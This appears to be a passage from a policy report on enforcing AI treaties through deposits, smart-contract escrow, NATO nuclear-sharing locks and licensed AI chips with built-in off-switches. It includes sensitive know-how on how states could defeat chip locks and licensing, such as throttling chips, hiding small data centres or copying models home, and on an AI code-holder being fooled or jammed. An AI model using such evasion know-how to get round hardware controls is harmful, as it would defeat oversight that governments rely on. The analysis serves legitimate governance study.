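Deposits are therefore best suited to limited violations, such as hiding a few thousand chips. They could still help against a larger violation if the state had to forfeit its deposit early. Suppose a project needs two years to produce a decisive weapon, and inspectors find it after two months. If the government gives up $50 billion and continues, it shows its rivals that it expects to gain something worth more than that, and they have 22 months to respond.

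### Escrow run by software

A smart contract could replace the Dutch bank and make the payment without a banker's cooperation. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record of who owns which digital tokens, kept in identical copies on many computers. Suppose two states each send the program tokens worth $5 billion. If it receives a message within five years, signed with an agreed digital key, that one state has broken the treaty, it sends that state's tokens to the other state or to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. Otherwise, it returns both states' tokens at the end of the five years.

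Such a program could fix the Security Account's main weakness by treating a failure to refill as a violation. If a state let its deposit stay below the minimum for 30 days, it would lose the rest. States would probably have to refill often, because tokens can lose value quickly. Bitcoin fell by about three-quarters in the year to November 2022.

Tokens tied to the dollar are steadier in value, but using them means relying on banks again. The company that issues them operates under some state's law, holds dollars or government bonds to back them, and can freeze them. Circle, an American issuer, froze tokens in August 2022 after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where tokens came from.

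A program can transfer only what exists on its own ledger. Governments could create a token representing a factory, an island or a central bank's reserves, and the program could assign it to the injured state within seconds. But the factory's guards would still take orders from the state that had lost the token. Courts could enforce the transfer, but only in a country that obeyed them.

Even ordinary tokens depend on the people who run the ledger. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the ledger and return the money. A government that lost $5 billion would have a strong reason to demand a similar change.

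The program also cannot detect what happens inside a data centre. It needs an outside source to report violations, which programmers call an oracle. Algeria served as the oracle in 1981 when it certified that the prisoners had left, and the tribunal did so when it issued an award. Whoever holds the signing key controls the deposits. If three of five inspectors had to sign, a violator could try to save its $5 billion deposit by bribing three of them with $100 million each to keep quiet. A rival state could spend the same amount to have them accuse an innocent one.

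An AI system could examine the inspection data and sign the findings itself. It might be harder to bribe, but each government would have to trust the people who trained it, the people who run it and the sensors that supply its data. The treaty would also need a rule for missing reports. If the program treats a month without an all-clear as a violation, a state that expels inspectors loses its deposit, a penalty the IAEA could never impose. However, a rival could then collect the money by jamming the signal. If missing reports have no consequence, a state that is cheating can keep its deposit by cutting the cable.

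Software would speed up payment, which was rarely the slow part in The Hague. The case about refilling the account took seven years because the two governments disagreed about what a clause required, and a program could not have settled that disagreement.

### Data centres on foreign soil

A country could deposit AI chips as collateral instead of money. Suppose it put a third of its chips in data centres in a neutral state, under a treaty that let the host cut the power if a tribunal found a violation. If the host did so, the country would lose expensive equipment and its forbidden project would slow down, so it would also gain less from cheating, whereas a country that forfeits cash can keep all its chips running.

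Ordinary chips fail Williamson's test because the host could seize them and use them itself. Chips that run only with the owner's digital keys would be better collateral, since the host could stop them without being able to use them. The owner would still worry that the host's engineers might copy the AI models stored there.

Choosing a host is also difficult. American companies are building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, though nobody has pledged them as security for a treaty. The Emirates rely on the United States for advanced chips and military protection, so they might not dare to switch the machines off, just as Qatar gave in over Iran's $6 billion. A rival power would be more willing to switch them off, but also more tempted to invent a reason to do so. If each rival hosted the other's chips, both would have something to lose. Some proposals would use more drastic means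 to make computing power a mutual hostage.

Chips also lose value within a few years as better ones appear. To maintain the deposit's value, the owner would have to keep sending new chips abroad, and it could stop doing so, as Iran stopped refilling its account. The owner could also copy its AI models home before breaking the treaty, give up the old chips held abroad, and continue with the two-thirds of its chips that had never left the country.

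## Weapons with two keys: NATO nuclear sharing and coded locks

A state that wants dominance badly enough will give up a deposit to get it. Two governments can go further and share control of the weapon itself, so that neither can fire it alone. From 1958 the United States did this with several allies, first with missiles that needed two keys and then with bombs that had coded locks. These arrangements were all between allies, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever held a key to the other's missiles.

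### Thor missiles in Britain

In February 1958, after 18 months of talks, Britain agreed to take 60 American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two countries divided control. The Royal Air Force (RAF) took over and crewed the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Launch orders came down separate chains from the Air Ministry in London and Strategic Air Command in the United States.

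At the launch site, an RAF officer and an American officer each had a key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so neither officer could launch an armed missile without the other.

The first plan kept the warheads in storage, which would have made American custody much firmer. But readying the missiles would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an airbase in eastern England, and 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which could then be ready in 15 minutes. After that, almost nothing except the American officer's key prevented the RAF from having a usable nuclear weapon.

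That key was an imperfect barrier. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles in a crisis, but find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American serviceman took part in each launch. Britain's veto was therefore stronger in practice, although the two were formally equal.

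The British veto also covered only those 60 missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had about 5,000 other warheads that could reach the Soviet Union without a British key. President Kennedy promised to telephone the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, before doing anything drastic. The Foreign Office's senior official, Harold Caccia, warned that this did not mean Britain would be consulted. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under UN supervision if that would help the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, back down, but Kennedy seems to have shown no interest.

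Britain had already decided to give up the missiles, which were expensive and unlikely to survive a Soviet first strike. The last ones left their stations in August 1963.

### Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The United States put 30 similar missiles, called Jupiters, in Italy and 15 in Turkey. The host countries were to own the missiles, and American custodians kept the warheads and one of the two keys. The Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who was always an American general, whereas Britain and the United States had handled the Thors between themselves.

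Some American officials doubted that one key was enough. Henry Owen of the State Department warned that the Jupiter missiles would give Turkey "continuing power to start general war" in haste or by mistake, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and his advisers also feared that someone might fire the Jupiters in Turkey without authority.

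To end the crisis, Kennedy secretly promised Khrushchev that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey. The Turkish government did not know about the deal. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told his Turkish counterpart that the United States had refused to discuss the missiles with Moscow, and presented their removal as an improvement. According to another National Security Archive account, Washington won Italian and Turkish agreement by offering to replace the Jupiters with newer Polaris missiles on submarines, for which Turkish officers would not have had keys.

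The holder of a second key can block a launch but cannot compel one. Turkey could have stopped the launch of a Jupiter missile from its soil, but it could not have made the American officer turn his key if Soviet troops had crossed the border, and it could not realistically have kept the warheads when the United States wanted them back. A host that relies on a shared weapon for its defence therefore depends on the other key-holder's willingness to fight.

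### "Token custody"

American law prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Defense Department argued that it kept possession of a weapon as long as an ally would need an "act of force" to take it. In January 1960 NATO's commander went further and put allied aircraft on alert with complete American bombs aboard. A declassified Pentagon history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015) says custody of the two-key missiles hung by "the thin thread" of one key.

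In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw such matters for Congress, visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. The group, led by Chet Holifield, concluded that the alert arrangements were probably inconsistent with the law, and that the Defense Department had made them without telling Congress. In later testimony to the committee (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), Holifield called what they had seen "just a token custody".

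The members worried more about what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt" than about a deliberate decision by an allied government. The Turkish army had seized power in May 1960. Committee staff said that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of Turkey during the coup. Norstad denied it and said officers had only done a routine review of their evacuation plans.

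A State Department summary of the committee's study, also published by the National Security Archive, lists six options for custody, ranging from full American possession to giving weapons to individual allies and including a multinational NATO force. The committee also wanted a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside the weapon, on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. One of its consultants, the physicist Harold Agnew, had suggested such a device during the trip.

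### What a coded lock does

Kennedy stopped sending weapons for allied forces until his officials had a plan for locks, according to the National Security Archive. In May 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four things a lock might do:

1. Stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle.
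4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

In a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Wiesner was confident about the first aim and fairly hopeful about the third. He left the second to others. He wrote that the fourth would need further work on ways to make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy's order of 6 June, National Security Action Memorandum 160, committed the government to locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces.

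A locked weapon will not arm until somebody enters the right code. Later locks also shut down after a limited number of wrong codes. If a code had six digits and the lock allowed ten attempts, a thief who guessed would have one chance in 100,000. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a US Department of Defense manual, also describes some weapons with critical parts that custodians can disable on command, and some that can detect tampering and disable themselves. According to the manual, such measures are meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

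A lock's value also depends on where the code is kept. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American custodian beside the weapon. A code kept in Washington protects a weapon from mutinous officers far better than one kept in the next room, but soldiers in the field then need a working line to Washington to use the weapon.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised this problem at the committee's hearing in September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but not for weapons entirely in American hands. If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be unable to use their bombs. He said that if the device were introduced too quickly, "We can be disarmed in effect". Holifield agreed, and hardly anyone in the room wanted locks on weapons held only by Americans,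 though everyone wanted them on weapons near other countries' soldiers.

The worry that locks could get in the way of a launch persisted. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a lock could never delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Britain still sends its missile submarines to sea without a coded lock controlled from London, so that their crews can retaliate even if London has been destroyed.

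John Pender, a State Department lawyer, thought a lock would probably remove the main motive for stealing a bomb, according to documents reprinted in OpEd News' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. A lock does not prevent theft, but rebels who need a weapon this week have little use for one that might work next year, though a government can wait longer.

### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory. The former Soviet republics agreed that Russia's president would decide on any launch only with the consent of Ukraine and the other two republics that had such weapons, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This gave Ukraine a formal veto, but the launch codes were in Moscow.

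Ukraine took the missile units into its own army in April 1992, according to the Moscow journal *Russia in Global Affairs*. Ukrainian soldiers now guarded the missiles, which gave Ukraine far more physical control than Turkey ever had over the Jupiters, but it still could not fire them.

Estimates of how long that would last varied. In the early 1990s senior Russian officers told Time magazine that Ukraine was trying hard to break the codes and would need six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) reports that Western analysts estimated 12 to 18 months for full operational control. The Belfer Center at Harvard says only that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked in "a relatively short time". These estimates may be too short, since the Russian officers had a reason to alarm Washington and people who regret Ukraine's disarmament have a reason to think its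 arsenal was nearly usable. But in all three accounts, a capable state could eventually overcome the locks.

Getting past the locks would not have given Ukraine a lasting deterrent. The Soviet defence ministry had managed warhead maintenance centrally, and urgent work had to be done at the Russian factory that made them. The missiles had been designed to reach North America, so most were poorly suited to deterring Moscow. The bombs and air-launched cruise missiles would have been more useful, and the Russian officers thought Ukraine was concentrating on those.

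Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in January 1994, about 25 months after the Soviet Union ended. That is longer than any of the estimates, so the locks alone cannot explain why Ukraine never became a nuclear power. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia threatened to cut off Ukraine's oil and gas, and the United States threatened it with isolation. The United States also offered money and help dismantling the missiles. In December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

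The locks gave the other governments time to apply this pressure. If Ukraine had inherited weapons that worked at once, it could have negotiated as a nuclear power from the first day. Instead it would have had to spend a year or so defeating the locks, with no usable weapon to protect it in the meantime, and Moscow and Washington could probably have detected the work. Such a lock is enough if the other parties are willing to respond and do so before the holder can defeat it.

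Moscow could use its codes to block a launch, but not to make Ukraine send the warheads back. Ukraine did that because of American pressure and pressure over its gas supply. Russia then held both the codes and the weapons. It seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, despite its promise to respect Ukraine's border.

### Joint ownership, and what NATO does now

American officials also considered letting the allies own weapons together. Under the most developed plan for a Multilateral Force, NATO countries would have shared the cost and ownership of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship was to have sailors from at least three countries, so that no government could order one home on its own. NATO navies tried mixed crews on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965, and the sailors worked together well enough.

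The plan failed over who could authorise a launch. The United States meant to keep its veto, so its allies would have paid for missiles they could not fire without American consent. West Germany was interested anyway because it had no nuclear weapons of its own. France refused to take part, Britain was reluctant, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964.

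Removing the American veto would have alarmed Congress, and giving every member a veto would have weakened the deterrent. If each government independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to retaliate after a Soviet attack, two governments would both agree 81% of the time, but seven would all agree only 48% of the time. The true figure might be higher, because allies under attack would influence one another, or lower, because a government whose cities were still intact would have a strong reason to hesitate.

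By 1966 NATO had settled for the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which allies discuss how the alliance might use American weapons. The United States kept custody of the weapons and still has it in 2026. The bombs now in Europe are B61-12s, a modernised version of a 1960s American design. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they are kept under American guard at six airbases in five countries (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey).

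In wartime, allied pilots could carry the bombs in their own aircraft. According to a NATO factsheet, this would need approval from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The president controls the codes, whereas the group and the prime minister have a political say but no lock that would stop him if he ignored them. The host government can refuse to let its aircraft take off, but American aircraft can also carry the bombs.

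| Weapon | Who held the missile or aircraft | Who could unlock the warhead | What the host could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | The RAF | An American officer with a key | Block a launch |
| Jupiter in Italy and Turkey | The host, with American help | An American officer with a key | Block a launch |
| Strategic missiles in Ukraine | Ukraine's army, from April 1992 | Moscow | Obstruct a launch, and work on defeating the locks |
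| B61-12 in Europe | The host's air force | The American president | Keep its own aircraft on the ground |

The United States has also planned for hosts that turn against the arrangement. In 1975, after Congress cut off military aid to Turkey, the Turkish government began closing American bases. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, proposed telling it that there had been some "mistake" and then removing the weapons. Doubts about the bombs in Turkey returned in 2019, during a dispute over Syria.

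More European governments nevertheless want to take part in nuclear sharing. Höller (2026), in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, described talks about new host countries, though no agreement was close. In July, n-tv's *Rutte* (2026) raised the question of whether American bombs were back at Lakenheath. Felstead (2026), in *Strategic shift*, described European nuclear strategy as changing as NATO prepared for Steadfast Noon, its yearly nuclear exercise. None of these reports suggests that the United States intends to give up the codes.

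### An AI that holds one key

Suppose two nuclear rivals sign a treaty against striking first, and each adds a lock to all its nuclear weapons. An AI system holds the codes. When a president orders a launch, the system releases the codes only if it finds that the other side has already attacked. It could do this for thousands of weapons in seconds, and a mutinous crew could not get the codes by overpowering a lone officer. The system could not start a war by itself, because it could not launch anything. This arrangement might be compatible with pledges to keep humans in charge of nuclear use.

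The system would have to judge within minutes whether an attack was real, using radars and satellites that belong to the two rivals. A government that wanted to strike first could feed it false evidence of an incoming missile. After striking, that government could try to blind the system so that the victim's weapons stayed locked.

Military planners measure this kind of risk. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction from the American command in charge of nuclear forces. The command tracks the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. If that probability were 95%, and the AI correctly released the codes 90% of the time, the chance of retaliation would fall to about 86%, and an attacker would still expect a devastating reply.

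But an attacker can choose when to strike. If it found a flaw in the AI system, or a way to jam the signal that carries the codes, it would wait to attack until it could use it. The chance of retaliation might then be close to zero, even if the system had passed every test for ten years. The same flaw would probably affect all the victim's weapons at once, whereas a broken radio on one submarine leaves the others able to fire. Lemnitzer feared being disarmed by accident if a headquarters was destroyed. If a rival held one of the keys, or a machine the rival might have corrupted did, a general would have to fear that the enemy had arranged to disarm him.

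The commitment problem also returns, because a state that kept a few unlocked missiles in a tunnel could dictate terms to a rival that had locked all of its own. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that every declared warhead had a working lock and that no undeclared warheads existed. A state could also start trying to defeat its own locks the day after it signed, and as the owner it would have the original blueprints and years to work. Locks that reported tampering would give a warning, as the IAEA's seals do, and the other side would then have to decide how to respond.

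The holder of both sides' codes would have more power than any custodian of a Thor missile. By releasing one country's codes and withholding the other's, it could decide who won a war. In peacetime, whoever controlled the AI could use the same threat to compel countries to give up territory or make trade concessions, as well as to block launches. The United States' allies could accept an American key because they expected to fight on the same side and had American troops on their soil, and some had weapons of their own. A nuclear power that let an outsider lock its whole arsenal would have no comparable protection.

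Rivals are more likely to accept shared locks on things they can survive without for a while. If a country's AI chips stop working for a week, it loses money and time, but its enemies cannot use that week to destroy it unless its armed forces depend on those chips. Some designers already propose chips whose rules could change only with signatures from several states.

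## AI chips that stop working without a licence

Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and only a few firms can make these chips. An enforcer that could stop them would not need soldiers or a bank's cooperation. In 2025 the researcher James Petrie published a design for a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps giving it permission. Nobody has built one yet. The US government already has a cruder power through export controls and its legal authority over American companies.

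### A short supply chain

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, but they depend on a few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023.

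Baruch's Authority would have had to take over uranium mines and plants in many countries, whereas a chip treaty could start by getting a few companies to change a design. If TSMC agreed to put locks on every AI chip it makes, nearly all new AI chips would have them.

Chips already sold are harder to control. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

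### How the off-switch works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has an allowance left. The owner tops up the allowance with operating licences, which are signed digital permissions that each cover a limited amount of work:

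1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. Each block generates a long random number, which the owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip becomes useless.

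The random number keeps an owner from using the same licence twice, because the next licence has to match a new number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10 trillion trillion. The block checks signatures with a public key, which can be used to verify a licence but not to create one, so somebody who took the chip apart would not find the secret key.

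Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, and would take up a similar share of its area. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 once designers add the protections that bank cards and payment terminals have. Five times as many would still be only 2.5% of the chip's total.

The large number of blocks also makes the chip harder to unlock. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, then do the same to thousands of other chips. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. A government that openly set its laboratories to work on unlocking its own chips would be harder to stop.

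Ansari expects such a government to be able to defeat some chips, but not thousands at a reasonable cost. Ansari sees a greater danger in a government secretly changing the design or the manufacturing so that every chip in a production run has the same hidden weakness. Ansari would settle for locks that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find later. Such locks would give other governments time to respond, as the codes in Ukraine's missiles did, but only if inspectors could still reach the chips.

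### Permission that runs out

Petrie rejects a simpler off-switch that would wait for a shutdown signal, because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. A government could defeat such a switch by unplugging a network cable, but doing this to a chip that needs fresh licences would stop it from working.

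Suppose each licence covers a week of work at full speed, and a forbidden training run takes two months. If the enforcer stops signing licences when it discovers the run, the chips can do at most one more week's work, or about an eighth of the run. Petrie's blocks count operations, not days, so the owner could spread that week's work over ten weeks by running the chips at a tenth of their speed, but would lose whatever was left of the licence if the power failed.

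If a licensing system fails, honest owners' chips stop working, whereas a failed remote off signal leaves a cheat's chips running. An earthquake could cut the cables that deliver licences, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends backup keys in several places and licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers for emergencies. A 30-day licence would protect honest owners better than a one-week licence, but it would also let a cheat finish half of a two-month run after the enforcer had stopped signing.

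Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie would therefore have several independent parties sign each licence and use different keys for different batches of chips. He doesn't settle who those parties should be, but mentions national regulators or treaty members.

### The earlier firmware design

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie proposed a quicker version that used firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. He thought a firmware update could add licensing within about a year to chips that already had certain security features, apparently including the H100.

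The firmware design needs no new chips, but it relies on a few security features, and defeating one of them may defeat the whole lock. Petrie's 2025 paper gives this weakness as the reason for spreading the lock across thousands of blocks. An update also reaches only the chips whose owners install it, and a government that planned to cheat would leave some chips without it.

Ansari describes a related scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial service that lets customers pay to unlock features already in their processors. Locking chip functions is therefore ordinary engineering, but building a lock that can withstand a government's attempts to break it is much harder.

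### What exists and what would take years

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they were to use in April 2026. Some of them are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls, closing a customer's cloud account |
| Needs engineering work | Software that estimates a chip's location, a registry of chips |
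| Needs research | Counting a chip's operations, proving how somebody trained a model, off-switches |
| Concept only | Training runs that cannot start until several parties sign |

Existing tools mostly provide information or depend on a government's power over companies in its own territory. Tools that would keep working against an unwilling government still need research. Nobody has manufactured Petrie's blocks or tested them against physical attack.

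Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Locks can be imposed on everyone only while chipmaking remains concentrated, which Ansari expects to last until between 2032 and 2036. If it ends in 2032, even the fastest programme would finish slightly too late. These estimates are rough. AI systems that help design chips might shorten the research, but chip plants and data centre owners would still need years to replace the old stock.

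Old chips without locks would need other controls. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes putting them all in monitored buildings, where the operator could cut the power from one place. This works for chips that governments declare. The paper finds that satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if its owner is not hiding it. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A government could divide 50,000 old chips among 50 sites that satellites would not spot. The chips would take longer to train one large model this way, but they would probably still be useful.

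### How the enforcer's hold would grow

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power in unlocked chips when a treaty takes effect, and every chip it buys afterwards has a lock. It buys 60 units in the first year and increases its purchases by half every year. It retires 20 units of old chips a year. A forbidden project would need 50 units at the start, and better methods halve that amount every year.

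| Years since the treaty | Unlocked units | Locked units | Share the enforcer could stop | Units the forbidden project needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 43% | 25 |
| 2 | 60 | 150 | 71% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 285 | 88% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 488 | 96% | 3.1 |

After four years the enforcer could stop almost all of the country's computing, but not the forbidden project, which would need only part of the old chips' capacity. If the project had still needed 50 units, the enforcer could have blocked it from the third year. A government that planned to cheat would also keep its old chips instead of retiring them.

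The enforcer's power to compel would grow every year without a new vote. In the first year, a shutdown would disable less than half of the country's computing power. By the fourth, it could stop hospitals, banks and perhaps the army. Because the modest power a government had granted would become an enormous one, the treaty would have to set limits from the start on the reasons for withholding a licence.

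It helps the enforcer that a project running on 20 units might break the treaty without gaining anything, since a rival could be using 500 units for permitted work, including defence. Old chips are most dangerous if the forbidden system is so capable that even a small copy gives its owner a decisive advantage.

### Nvidia and Beijing against kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to meet American export rules for China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress to track chips, and American experts who had said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips gave outsiders any way to control them.

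A few days later Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a switch built permanently into a chip would help hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an American government device from the 1990s that encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found a flaw in it, few people wanted it, and the government abandoned it.

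Nvidia's objection is serious, even though the company had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect. An off-switch that every party knew about and could examine would not be a secret backdoor, and Petrie's blocks need not read anybody's data. But the blocks would make a large part of the world's computing depend on a few signing keys, which intelligence services would want to steal. Petrie's own list of dangers includes the theft of these keys.

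The H20 dispute also shows that buyers can suspect a lock before any exists. Nvidia could deny having a kill switch, but it is hard to prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors contains no hidden one. An American law requiring chip tracking would make the denial harder for Chinese buyers to believe.

Lennart Heim, one of the best-known proponents of governing AI through computing power, has been cautious about chips that stop working without a licence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper of which he was a lead author, calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as quoted by Ansari. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield also warned that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and strengthen those who already control most of the chips. Petrie has since answered part of the technical criticism with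 a detailed circuit design, though not a working circuit. Better engineering would make the concerns about civil liberties and concentrated power more pressing.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, is the American bill closest to these ideas. It would require tracking, but not an off-switch. In the version described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could show where their chips were through inspections, signed statements or signals from the chips.

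Servers can check a chip's location by timing its replies, because signals cannot travel faster than light. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives a valid reply within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

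In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

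Nvidia then announced, on 30 November, that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses data from servers and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), about one in 200 of the frontier chips Epoch counted. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), cautioned against seeing it as a remote shutdown system and noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or whether it would include older equipment.

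The bill has come close to passing. In July 2026 senators moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November, after a spying scandal, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

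The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other bills in the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress had not yet released the final defence bill on 4 December, so the Act was not yet law.

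Tracking would give a treaty's enforcer only reports. If a chip disappeared in Malaysia and turned up in China, the American government would learn that something was wrong, but the chip would keep working. Tracking could still be a step towards licensing, because an enforcer that wants to withhold licences from chips in a particular country first has to know which chips are there.

### Making chips at home, or needing fewer

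A country that dislikes the terms of a licence can try to make its own chips. Suppose the country in the earlier example made a third of its new chips at home, without locks. After four years the enforcer could stop 64% of the country's computing power instead of 96%, leaving it with about 180 unlocked units instead of 20.

Experts disagree about how soon China could do this on a large scale. Ansari cites one view that independence is "years if not decades away", and another that some Chinese chips are catching up with recent Western designs. Overly strict controls may also speed up China's progress. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which such controls accelerate a rival's own chipmaking, while lax ones allow smuggling.

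A treaty that bound China could require Chinese plants to build the same locks into their chips. Each side would then have to check that the other's chips contained the agreed circuit and nothing else. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing the layers, which could reveal a changed design but would expose trade secrets. If each power instead licensed the chips it sold to the other, each could stop some of the other's chips from working by withholding licences. Some proposals use this idea as a basis for mutual deterrence.

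Cheaper computation would weaken the locks even if every country used them. Ansari notes that adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the most advanced ones, but if a treaty let chips run ordinary work, its enforcers would find it increasingly difficult to tell which jobs were dangerous.

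An enforcer could respond by lowering the threshold above which computing needs permission. It would then have to license universities and small businesses as well as the biggest laboratories, and its mistakes would affect many more people. It could also require better evidence about what each computing job does, but this would expose more of the users' secrets to it.

### Who can stop AI today

The United States holds more of this power than any other government, largely because American companies and technology are important to the supply chain. Congress gave the executive branch authority over exports. Other countries did not vote on it, although some, including the Netherlands and Japan, have introduced their own controls under American pressure.

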